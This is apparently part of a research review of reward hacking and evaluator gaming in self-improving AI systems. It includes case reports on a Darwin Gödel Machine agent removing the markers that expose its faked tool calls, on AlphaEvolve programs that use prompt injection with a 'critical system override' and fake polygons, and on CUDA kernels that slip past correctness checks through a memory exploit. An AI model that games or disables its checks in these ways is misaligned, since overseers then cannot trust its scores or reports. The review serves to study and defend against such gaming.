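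Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development may meet these conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. His premises use a minimal definition, which covers a breeder choosing puppies as well as wolves competing in a forest, but his conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Dog breeding also had variation, heredity and differences in reproduction, yet it produced many meek and obedient breeds because breeders killed animals that attacked people or kept them from reproducing.

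They call such a process domestication, meaning that people control which individuals reproduce. Whether domesticated individuals are safe depends on what the breeder wants, and breeders have also produced fighting dogs.

Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's later idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. One is whether traits pass only from parents to offspring. When developers copy ideas from each other, lineages mix and natural selection explains less, much as in ADAS. They consider the most important respect to be how far intelligent agents direct the process, by designing the variations or by choosing which ones to keep. They think guided selection matters more than guided variation, because even with random variation an intelligent selector determines which traits spread.

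An archive whose editing model is given the score logs is less Darwinian in this sense, and more of the change will show up in the transmission term. But guided variation gives little protection against gaming. A model that has learned how the evaluator works may find in one edit an exploit that random changes would take thousands of attempts to find. Its foresight helps when its edits are aimed at improving performance on the task rather than just raising the score.

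Their point about guided selection is also less reassuring here than it is for a company choosing which product to release. The archive is domesticated in their sense, because people write the selection rule. But during the run a formula picks the parents, usually without anyone looking at them first. The developers are like a breeder who chooses dogs by their race times without ever seeing them, and who would therefore favour a dog that had learned to cut across the middle of the track.

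Boudry and Friederich answer a related worry, that AI systems are too opaque for people to select them well. They point out that breeders shaped animals for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. But those breeders could see whether a dog bit people, while an evaluator that measures only the pass rate doesn't show developers how a variant passes.

Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow for archives either. Benchmark scores don't directly reward self-preservation or acquiring resources, and a variant in the Darwin Gödel Machine stays in the archive however badly it scores. A drive to survive would help a variant only if it raised the score, and a variant can game the benchmark without one. Evidence that selection spreads gaming in an archive would therefore support a narrower claim than Hendrycks's, that selection favours whatever the evaluator rewards, including by mistake.

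The mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) also makes the outcome depend on what the environment rewards. In each generation, every copy of an agent either pursues its task or follows a rule of conduct, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in the rest. A lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run splits its copies 80 to 20, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time. But if the environment rewards only the task, copies that follow the rule slow the lineage's growth. A fixed benchmark that measures only task success is such an environment. Unlike the model, an archive may keep variants that score poorly, so rule-following variants would become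 rarer without disappearing.

Brennan and colleagues also mention an older description of cultural evolution as "essentially Lamarckian", because what one generation learns passes directly to later ones. An editing model that reads score logs works similarly, which complicates the Price equation. If the model writes a gaming edit because it saw in the log which tests failed, the edit counts as transmission even though the score prompted it. The transmission term therefore combines habits the model would show under any evaluator with its responses to this one. To separate them, researchers would have to compare runs in which the model sees the scores with runs in which it does not. One simulated-market experiment comes close by hiding the incentives from the editing model.

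### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

How far a harmful trait spreads should depend on how well the test used for selection measures what people care about. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explores this with a simulated population whose members reproduce according to their scores on an imperfect alignment test. The simulation uses no real language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a numerical alignment signal, which raises or lowers the test score, and a numerical true value, which represents the good or harm it does in the world. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value.

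The correlation between signal and true value, ρ, represents the quality of the test. At ρ = 0 the signal carries no information about the value, and at ρ = 1 the two agree completely. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the score is the average signal of those beliefs. A model's chance of reproducing is proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets the strength of selection, and true value has no direct effect on it.

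In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their parents, so the transmission term is zero and any change comes from selection or drift. Eicher ran each setting 50 times. At ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs made up 34.7 percent of the final population, compared with an expected 25 percent in the initial random draw. Their share fell steadily as ρ increased and reached zero at ρ = 1, while average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40. Even at ρ = 0.8, the outcome varied from run to run.

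The average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 at every value of ρ, so a developer who saw only the scores could not have told a harmless population from one in which a third of the beliefs were deceptive.

Stronger selection mostly made the population settle faster. The final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19 and 21 percent across the whole range of β. If archives behaved the same way, a weaker preference for high scorers would delay gaming but not prevent it. But this result comes from a population that never gains new beliefs, which is unlike an archive.

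Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: benign (high signal, high value), neutral (both slightly positive) and deceptive (high signal, negative value). When the deceptive cluster supplied 10 percent of the beliefs at the start, the final deceptive share was 31.8 percent. The true increase is probably smaller than the threefold difference between these figures, because the final share includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Some of those will come from the neutral cluster, whose average value is barely above zero.

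Another version added mutation, which swaps some of an offspring's beliefs for random ones from the pool. Under strong selection, the average score rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it, because selection had new variation to act on. True value did not rise with the score, and it slipped from −0.058 to −0.083 as selection became stronger. When similar beliefs also tended to respond to the same questions, scores rose to 0.99. Eicher suggests that beliefs with weak signals then "piggy back" on beliefs with strong ones, a form of hitchhiking, though this can't be shown from the scores alone.

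Changing the test during the run helped only when Eicher combined several measures. New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Gradually increasing the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 points but also lowered scores. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, with no significant loss of score. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

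The simulation leaves out a language model's ability to read the results and write something new to fit the test, which is the part of an archive that matters most for transmission bias. Its mutations are instead random draws from a fixed pool. All evaluators are alike, and beliefs act independently and keep the same value throughout, whereas in a real agent a harmless tool can become harmful when a later edit uses it differently. The simulation therefore shows that selection on a poor test can spread harmful traits even if the editor does nothing to favor them, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in archives.

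### Trait spread in reinforcement learning

Researchers face a similar problem when reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. A trait may become common because training rewards it or because the model was already inclined towards it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. Van der Weij and colleagues also tested the framework on different models and training pipelines.

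*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine one such trait, reasoning about how to get reward. In the toy model, more varied training makes this reasoning more likely to emerge. The less likely a model is to reason about reward initially, the more varied its training has to be for that reasoning to dominate. On a plot with logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

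These results concern changes to parameters, so they don't transfer directly to an archive in which the model is frozen. If something similar holds for scaffolds, selection on a single benchmark would favour tricks that exploit its particular flaws, while selection on varied tasks would favour tricks that work across many of them, such as searching the file system for the scoring code.

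## Case report: the Darwin Gödel Machine removes the markers that expose its errors

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem the score was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues describe the incident in an appendix and include the code change responsible, so readers can check how the gaming worked.

### Fake test results

The experiment began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the frozen model behind the agents. In very long conversations, Claude sometimes wrote a tool request and an invented result as ordinary text, and no tool ran.

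In the paper's example, Claude was working on Django, a Python web framework, and had instructions for running Django's tests. It wrote a test command, followed by invented output in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had verified and said the speed was expected because the tests only simulated the real database program. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory, says in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such text stays in the conversation, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

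### The score and the markers

Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for agents that did not fake tool use. They ran it for 150 iterations with the same settings as the main experiments, apart from the scoring and the number of tasks. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that faked tool use on one task was likely to do so on others.

An agent could earn up to two points per task. It got the first if the evaluator found no fake tool use in the log. It could then get the second if it had used tools in every call to Claude. Without this second point, an agent could have earned full marks by never using tools. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks.

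To detect faked tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers whenever a tool actually ran. The evaluator then searched for these markers in the text Claude had written. Only the agent's code should produce them, so a marker in Claude's text meant that Claude was imitating a tool call.

This method works only if Claude copies the markers along with the rest of the log. The Django example suggests that it would, because the fake transcript's four headings, for the tool used, its input, its result and the response, match the names of the four markers in the agent's code.

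Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself. They could not protect the markers this way, because the code that wrote them was part of the agent, and the agent could edit it. They relied instead on an instruction not to change the markers.

### Nodes 96 and 114

The paper singles out two agents from the run, which it calls node 96 and node 114 after their positions in the archive.

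Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls to make fake ones easier to detect. They then tried various remedies, one of which deleted fake tool use from the output text when the agent determined that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard node 96 as a partial solution that involved no gaming.

That remedy is a borderline case, though. It may have helped, since a fake test result removed from the conversation can't mislead the agent later. But it also deletes what the evaluator looks for, and we can't tell from the score which effect raised it.

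The difference between the two agents' scores is also smaller than it looks. If each point was all or nothing, node 96's score of 1.67 means it earned five of six points, with both points on two tasks and only the first point on the other. In that case, the evaluator found no fake tool use on any task, and node 96 lost a point only because it used no tool in one call to Claude. Claude's answers vary between attempts, so node 96 might have scored differently if the test were repeated.

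Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications to the starting agent. The second removed the code that wrote the markers. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

### What the edit changed

Before the edit, the agent's code logged the tool's name, input and result after each tool call as three separate entries, each with its own marker. The new code combined these into one entry with the ordinary label "tool_invocation". It made a similar change to the entry for Claude's response to the tool result. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers". In the lines the paper prints, the edit removed only the markers and kept all the information about tool calls.

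The evaluator counted Claude's text as free of fakes if it contained no markers. Once the log contained no markers, Claude probably had none to copy. Any fake tool call it then wrote would resemble the new format, which the evaluator did not check for. Zhang and colleagues say only that the edit bypassed their detection function, so this last step is an inference from the code and their description of the check.

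The second point, for using tools in every call, is harder to explain. Node 114 needed it to reach 2.0, but if the evaluator had counted markers to detect tool use, the agent would have lost this point by removing them. Either the evaluator had another way to recognise tool use, or it gave the point when it found nothing to check, and it's unclear from the appendix which.

A safer evaluator would have kept its own record of tool calls. The agents ran in an isolated environment, and software outside the agent could have recorded the commands that ran there. The evaluator could then have compared that record with Claude's text, and editing the agent's log would not have changed the score.

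### The habit, the edit and the score

The fake test results, the removal of the markers and the perfect score have different causes, and selection could have affected each differently. Accounts of this incident often treat them as one event.

In the main runs, an agent's score depended on the benchmark's private tests, and a fake test log could not make those pass. It could even lower the score, because an agent that treats its code as having passed is less likely to fix it. Sakana AI nevertheless gives the fake test results as an example of the system hacking its reward function. The fakes came from the frozen model, which tended to produce them even in the starting agent, before the system had selected anything. Every later agent ran on the same model and inherited this tendency, although its scaffold could make the fakes more or less frequent.

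Node 114's parent wrote the markers and node 114 did not, so their removal was a new variation. Its appearance belongs entirely to the transmission term of the Price equation.

It is unknown how often the models wrote such edits, because the paper discusses only the two highest scorers from 150 attempts. Other agents may also have lost their markers but scored poorly, for example because another part of the edit broke something. Sakana AI writes that the system removed the markers "in some cases", but the paper documents only this one.

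Selection could favor node 114 because of its perfect score, but the trait could spread only if the node had offspring. The appendix includes a family tree of the run, though the accompanying discussion mentions no descendants of node 114.

The selection rule from the main experiments would have ruled them out, because it excludes agents with perfect scores from becoming parents. That rule expects scores between 0 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to a scale of 0 to 2. There are two obvious possibilities:

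- If they halved the scores, node 114 had exactly 1 and could not reproduce. Node 96 had 0.83, which made it eligible, and its score factor in the formula was 0.97 out of a possible 1.
- If they used the scores unchanged, the rule excluded every agent with a score of 1 or more, so neither node could reproduce.

Node 114 could have had offspring only if the researchers had also changed the exclusion. With halved scores, its factor would then have been 0.99, barely higher than node 96's. But if the agent would have scored zero without gaming, its factor would have been 0.007, so the gain from gaming would still have been very large.

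Restoring the markers in node 114 and rerunning the three tasks would measure that gain. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, nor do they give the parent's score, which would allow a rough estimate. The incident therefore shows that the models could write an edit that defeated the evaluator and that the evaluator gave it the highest possible score. It provides no evidence that selection then spread the edit.

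### When the agent could see the checker

Zhang and colleagues also mention that objective hacking was more frequent when they did not hide the checking functions. They give no rates and don't say how many runs they compared.

Even so, the remark is relevant to where gaming comes from. Hiding the functions changes what the editing model can read, but not what earns points or how the system picks parents. A model that knows which text the evaluator searches for can tailor its edits to that search. If gaming increased only because the model could read the functions, the extra gaming began with the edits and not with the selection rule.

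A more mundane possible explanation is that agents that could see the checking functions could also edit them, and so had more evaluation code to break, including by accident. The paper does not say whether they could edit these functions.

A proper comparison would also have to count new gaming edits separately from inherited ones, but it would be fairly cheap. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350 by the paper's estimate. At that rate, testing 150 agents on three tasks each would cost about $2,600, plus the cost of writing the edits, compared with about $22,000 for a full run of the main SWE-bench experiment.

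### Clumsy refactoring or deliberate cheating

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the system "deliberately" removed the markers. Sakana AI's post also implies intent, calling for more work to prevent the model from "attempting to cheat". The paper uses more restrained language, describing the incident as objective hacking, which it defines by what the system optimises. Its safety discussion reports no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents.

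The innocent reading is that the edit was a clumsy refactoring, a reorganisation of code that is supposed to leave its behaviour unchanged. Much of the printed code fits this. Programmers often replace several loosely related log entries with one structured entry. The new code also checks that a response contains text before recording it, which is sensible and has no obvious connection with cheating. The comment also mentions the removal of the markers, which a deliberate cheat might have been expected to hide.

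Logging was also an obvious place to start. Node 96's ancestors began there, and Wang and colleagues later traced many of the problems they flagged in the main runs to record-keeping code. Removing the markers could have been a real attempt at a fix, though it didn't work. Claude's fakes imitated the text of its logs, so a programmer might hope that a different log format would leave it with less to imitate.

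The instruction not to change the markers is the best evidence for deliberate cheating. The comment names the markers, so it is hard to argue that the agent removed them unknowingly. The instruction may also have suggested to the agent that the markers affected the score, even though the checking functions were hidden. If gaming became more common when the agent could see those functions, the models may have been willing to use what they knew about the evaluator.

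It is also unclear which model cheated, if either did. As in the main experiments, o1 proposed each change and Claude wrote the code. Perhaps o1 asked for a structured log and Claude followed the request too literally. Or o1 may have made a harmless proposal and Claude dropped the markers while carrying it out. The paper doesn't specify which model received the instruction about the markers, or whether o1 could see the checking functions. If only o1 had the instruction, Claude cannot have knowingly disobeyed it.

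The perfect score is weak evidence of intent, although it makes the edit look suspicious. The system produced up to 150 agents, and node 114 attracted attention because it scored highest. An accidental edit that disabled the detector would have scored just as high and attracted the same attention, because the evaluator gives high scores to edits that defeat it, whatever the reason for them.

The printed code looks somewhat more like a clumsy refactoring than a deliberate cheat, mainly because the edit shows so plainly what it replaces. But an agent refactoring in good faith would be unlikely to overlook an explicit instruction, and the code alone can't rule out cheating.

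Zhang and colleagues have published the models' output logs from the paper's experiments, which might settle whether this change was deliberate. If o1's request for the change mentions the detector or the score, that would favour the deliberate reading. If it mentions only tidier logs, and Claude's messages don't discuss the score either, the refactoring explanation would be much more likely.

The answer would apply only to these two models. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the kinds of cheating in its evaluations vary widely between models. It thinks the details of a model's training strongly influence this behaviour, so a newer model in the same loop might respond quite differently to an instruction to leave the markers alone.

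## Case reports: evolved programs that exploit their evaluators

Node 114 gained its perfect score by changing code that the evaluator relied on. Other evolved programs have produced answers that their evaluators wrongly accepted, without changing such code. Users of AlphaEvolve have reported several such cases. Sakana AI had to correct its claims about a system for evolving graphics-card code after outsiders found that some of the code bypassed the correctness check.

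### Polygons with overlapping corners

Bogdan Georgiev and three colleagues, among them the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They mention a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. In a blog post about the work (*math discovery at scale*, 2025), Tao describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good" at finding these loopholes.

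Tao's main example is the geometry question of whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve promptly produced polygons with many vertices in almost the same place.

Suppose the evaluator accepts differences in distance of up to a millionth. A triangle with sides of length 1 can have each corner replaced with four vertices, all within a ten-millionth of each other. The resulting shape has 12 vertices but looks like a triangle. From any vertex, the four vertices at another corner are all about 1 away, and their distances differ by at most a ten-millionth, so every vertex passes.

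A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because the program can move the vertices closer together. Even a tolerance of zero can fail, since computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. The point (0, 0) is exactly 1 away from (1, 0) and slightly more than 1 away from (1, 0.000000001), but the computer rounds both distances to 1.

Exact arithmetic removes this loophole. If the evaluator works with fractions, the squares of those two distances are 1 and 1 + 1/10¹⁸, which differ, so the polygon fails. Tao also suggests interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. That works better for checking that a shape fits inside a space than for this problem, because two narrow ranges can prove that distances differ but rarely that they are equal.

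The drawback of an exact test is that a near miss fails just like a hopeless attempt, which leaves selection nothing to work with. Georgiev and colleagues therefore used a graded score. For each vertex, they took four similar distances d₁ to d₄ with mean d and calculated

error = the largest of the ratios d/dᵢ and dᵢ/d

A perfect vertex has an error of 1. The revised score divides the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, and lower scores are better. The fake polygon above has an error of almost exactly 1, but its shortest side is at most a ten-millionth, so it scores at least 100 trillion. A genuine near miss with an error of 1.05 and a shortest side of 0.1 scores 105.

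With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three equidistant others, but none with four. Its earlier apparent successes had all exploited the old score. Exploits are particularly likely to be selected on problems that may have no solution, since no legitimate program can match their score.

### Gaps between the checks

Several other loopholes came from evaluators that tested a condition at a limited number of points. For instance, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive at 1,000 points, a program can submit a function that dips below zero between them.

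The moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor, has a similar weakness. AlphaEvolve's programs propose a path, and the evaluator works out the largest sofa that can follow it. If the evaluator checks only the positions listed in the path, the sofa can pass through a wall while moving from one position to the next. Georgiev and colleagues therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional version, this gave a volume of at least 1.81, less than 2 percent below their looser estimate of 1.84.

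More recent work on the three-dimensional problem uses a quick estimate to rank candidates and a separate, rigorous calculation to certify the winners. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reports that the quick score for one path was 1.88134775 or 1.88134813, depending on how the graphics card divided its memory. A search that keeps every tiny improvement could select for such rounding differences. To prevent this, the researchers compared two paths only under identical settings.

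A gap in the tests can also misdirect the search even when the result wouldn't be considered cheating. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt specified a method that worked on grids of every size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares. Because programs were selected by their scores and not by whether they met the prompt's requirement, one resulting program was optimal for all the perfect squares but erratic at other sizes.

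### Programs that tricked a language model

In two of the mathematicians' experiments, evolved programs could send questions to a language model. Evaluating one program took dozens or hundreds of these queries, so the team used very cheap models, which were easy to manipulate.

In the first experiment, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to ask simple questions of an "oracle", a model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. Some phrasings made the oracle reveal the formula anyway. For example, when asked whether the function was periodic, it might mention that the function was 1/(x+6). The best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract the formula. The team restricted the oracle to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, although the oracle still often gave wrong answers.

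The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about door A. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the guards were played by cheap language models, which made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you...", so this strategy earned only $83 on average.

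Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The model writing the edits then proposed prompt injection (text that overrides another model's instructions) and wrote: "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". Telling a guard to answer as if it were the truthful one earned $98. Announcing a "critical system override" that suspended the guards' personalities earned the full $110.

The origin of this exploit is much clearer than the origin of node 114's edit, because the editing model wrote down its aim. It had identified the guards' mistakes as the obstacle and designed an attack on them. In the Price equation, the attack's first appearance belongs to the transmission term. Selection could then favour it because successive versions earned more, but the paper gives no lineages from which to calculate how much selection contributed.

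The evaluator also underpaid the honest program, whose correct reasoning should have earned $110. Prompt injection only recovered the money lost to the guards' errors. An evaluator that marks down correct solutions gives cheating an advantage even when an honest solution exists.

### Google's advice to customers

AlphaEvolve's commercial users receive explicit warnings about such problems. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes three risks.

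The first problem arises when the score is a weighted sum of several measures, because the search may raise the easiest one and ignore the rest. Google's remedy is to reduce that measure's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

The second problem is that breaking a rule may raise the score. Suppose a delivery plan earns one point per parcel and loses five for each overloaded van. If overloading a van lets it carry 20 more parcels, the plan gains a net 15 points. Google recommends making the penalty much larger and, if the problem continues, stating in the prompt that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

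Evolved programs can exploit the evaluation function itself, through rounding errors or leaked test data. The recommended response is to fix the random seeds, which makes scores repeatable, and then check the winners on held-out data. The held-out check matters because fixed seeds give programs the same random inputs every time, so a program can overfit to them.

Google also lists five general countermeasures. It gives reasons for only some of them, but the purpose of the others is fairly clear from how Python works.

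| Countermeasure | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Reject code that uses `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr` | Programs that read files, inspect or alter the evaluator, or hide commands in text |
| Compare the code outside the editable blocks with the original | Edits to parts of the program that should stay fixed |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Programs whose results depend on lucky random draws |
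| Check how long the program takes | Hard-coded answers, which may return in microseconds |
| Keep the scoring code in a file the language model can't see | Edits tailored to the details of the scoring |

None of the five checks would have caught the fake polygons. A program can produce them without using forbidden commands, return the same polygon every time and run for a normal amount of time. Hiding the scoring code might delay the exploit, but the model can still infer from its scores that crowded vertices are rewarded. The guard puzzle's exploit was an ordinary English sentence, which these checks would also pass.

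Google's two pages on scoring are also in tension. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends graded penalties even for hard limits, for the same reason that it favours partial credit for broken programs. But graded penalties allow the delivery plan to score higher by breaking the rules. The same page suggests scores such as −10,000 for programs that fail verification, which removes that advantage but also most of the guidance that graded penalties provide.

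These measures mostly protect a sound score from tampering, but they can't show whether the score measures the right thing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, another paper by AlphaEvolve users, leaves that to the mathematician, who must design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" (2026). Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets a higher standard for results, requiring either a computer-checkable proof or an expert to certify that the result is correct.

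### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for evolving kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia graphics cards. The evaluator measured each kernel's speed and checked its output against that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Language models then wrote new kernels after being shown up to five that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest.

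A kernel that fooled the output check and finished almost instantly would become the top example for the next round. The system also stored successful kernels in an archive and could show them to the models as examples for related tasks, so an exploit could spread from one task to another.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. It reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations, and Sakana AI advertised gains of 10 to 100 times. The company had already discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025).

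Sakana AI had released its kernels, which let a Twitter user called main_horse test them and help to identify a further exploit. By 24 February, the company had acknowledged a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised and promised a revision. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, covered the incident the same day.

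Sakana AI used the KernelBench benchmark, but its statement doesn't explain the memory exploit in detail. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes an exploit that fits the statement. The evaluator first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. The kernel then requests space for its output, receives the same piece of memory and does nothing. The evaluator reads PyTorch's answer from that memory and passes the kernel, which appears extremely fast because it has done no work.

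Sakana AI gave no corrected figures for the February results in the documents that followed. One version of the February report describes the exploit but still gives the 1.52 median and the 50-fold gains. Sakana AI later replaced the announcement with the abstract of a new paper, which omits the claim of 10- to 100-fold gains.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reran the approach with newer models on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, or 1.49 times with "contaminated" tasks excluded. These figures come from new kernels, so they don't show how much of the February speed-up was real.

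They are also a poor measure of cheating. The paper prints two "cheating" kernels, and both appear to use legitimate mathematical shortcuts:

- One multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. This only requires scaling each row. PyTorch's version did a full multiplication, zeros included, so the kernel was 51 times faster.
- The other skips a step called softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. In this task the list had only one number, so the result was always 1. The kernel used that constant and ran 124 times faster.

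Here the problem is a slow comparison program and a badly designed task. A kernel that returns leftover memory is different because it would produce garbage outside the test. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 reflects flawed comparisons as well as any real cheating.

The new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests kernels with several starting states and input sizes and measures their speed in more than one way. The best kernels ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch on its tasks. Some were still fitted to the conditions of the search and slowed down on input sizes that the search had not used.

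Stanford's laboratory also repaired many KernelBench tasks, but warns that new exploits appear after each patch, "often even harder to detect". It therefore recommends checking whether a kernel runs faster than the hardware allows, which doesn't require knowing the exploit. For example, multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the relevant precision. The multiplication must therefore take at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that finishes sooner hasn't done it. A kernel that cheats but takes a plausible amount of time would still pass.

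### Whether a program can be misaligned

A program that draws a fake polygon has no goals and affects nothing outside its test. Whether it has a misaligned trait depends partly on the definition. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, describes an agent that optimises a reward signal at the expense of the designer's intent, which seems to exclude this program. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". That wording doesn't require goals and would fit an evolving population of programs quite well.

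The best reason to count such programs is that they arise in the same way as gaming agents. A language model writes a variant, an imperfect evaluator overrates it, and the system uses it to produce more. In both cases, the cause is a gap between the score and what the developers wanted. Selection can spread a trick through a population of polygon programs even if the trick involves no goals. Node 114's trait was only a few lines of logging code, and the report of that incident gives no clear evidence of a goal either.

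However, safety researchers care about misalignment largely because it can carry over to new situations. An agent whose prompt tells it to delete failing tests may do so in any project it works on. The polygon program's exploit has no other situation to carry over to. Once someone corrects the evaluator, the program is just a wrong answer, and calling it misaligned adds no information.

The second argument is more convincing for the polygons, which are good evidence about evaluators and selection but weak evidence about misaligned agents. The memory-exploiting kernels are slightly stronger evidence about misaligned agents, because someone could install one in a real system, where it would fail. The guard-puzzle program is stronger still, because it manipulates another model and its override message might work on models elsewhere.

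In all these cases, the language model that writes the edits is the part most likely to behave similarly on another task. It proposed prompt injection in a logic puzzle without any instruction to cheat, and the run does not change it. A researcher interested in misaligned dispositions would learn more from testing that model on other tasks than from studying the programs it wrote.

### What the reports leave out

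Georgiev and colleagues reported results for all 67 of their problems, including the failures. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But they didn't report how many problems had programs that cheated, or what share of programs did so. It is also often unclear from their descriptions whether they added a safeguard in response to an exploit or as a precaution.

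Sakana AI's accounts are no more precise. The company wrote in its public statement that kernels avoided the correctness check in "a number of cases", and in its report that they did so in "a small percentage of cases". Ten exploiting kernels would be 10% of 100 attempts but about 0.03% of 30,000, and neither phrase gives a number from which to calculate the rate.

People are also more likely to notice exploits that produce dramatic results. A 100-fold speed-up or a sudden solution to a hard geometry problem invites suspicion, but a 1.3-fold speed-up that a kernel gets by cheating looks like ordinary progress. If a program games its evaluator and still scores poorly, people may never examine it. The known cases therefore overrepresent spectacular exploits, and their number depends on how hard people looked. They can't show whether gaming is common, whether it becomes more common during a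 run, or whether one system is more prone to it than another.

Researchers can count exploits where developers have released enough data. Sakana AI's archive contains the code, speeds and error messages for 30,615 kernels, of which 13,134 failed its checks. The other 17,481 are labeled correct, but those labels come from the kind of evaluator that the kernels had exploited, so a researcher would have to retest those kernels.

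## Audits of the released archives

Case reports cover only the incidents that somebody noticed. But the developers of several systems have published their logs, so other researchers can examine every change in a run. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the changes from the main runs of ADAS, AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. They also included ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its task files and shared settings but does not evolve its own scaffold.

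In three of the five systems, the model flagged harness tampering in most iterations. How much this reveals about misalignment depends on what counts as tampering, how often the model was wrong, and whether selection contributed to the result.

### How the audit classifies an edit

Wang and colleagues give each case of tampering two labels. One is the role of the affected code in the self-improvement loop, and there are five roles:

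- Execution code loads and runs a variant.
- Evaluation code turns the variant's output into a score or judgment.
- Selection code accepts, rejects or promotes variants.
- Recording code stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation code passes variants, records or memory on to later iterations.

The other label is the obligation that the edit breaks. The conditions in this table are theirs, but most of the examples are only illustrations.

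| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Counting a test as passed because it ran |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | Saving an accuracy of 1.0 whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure for a calculation or decision | Skipping a required second round of tests |
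| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading the held-out answers |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | Rewriting a test that guards against cheating |
| Provenance | Each item is credited to the right variant, run and source | Filing a parent's score under its child's name |
| Completeness | Every required item is present when needed | Averaging over only the tasks that finished |

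In the paper's own example, the system calculates the accuracy correctly, but an edit overwrites it just before it is saved. The role is therefore recording, and the broken obligation is representational fidelity. If the edit had changed the calculation itself, the role would have been evaluation.

### How accurate the auditors were

Wang and colleagues graded the auditors on planted tampering. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair belong at the same place in the code and appear to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. For example, both might change how the system saves its accuracy, but one saves the true figure while the other always saves 1.0.

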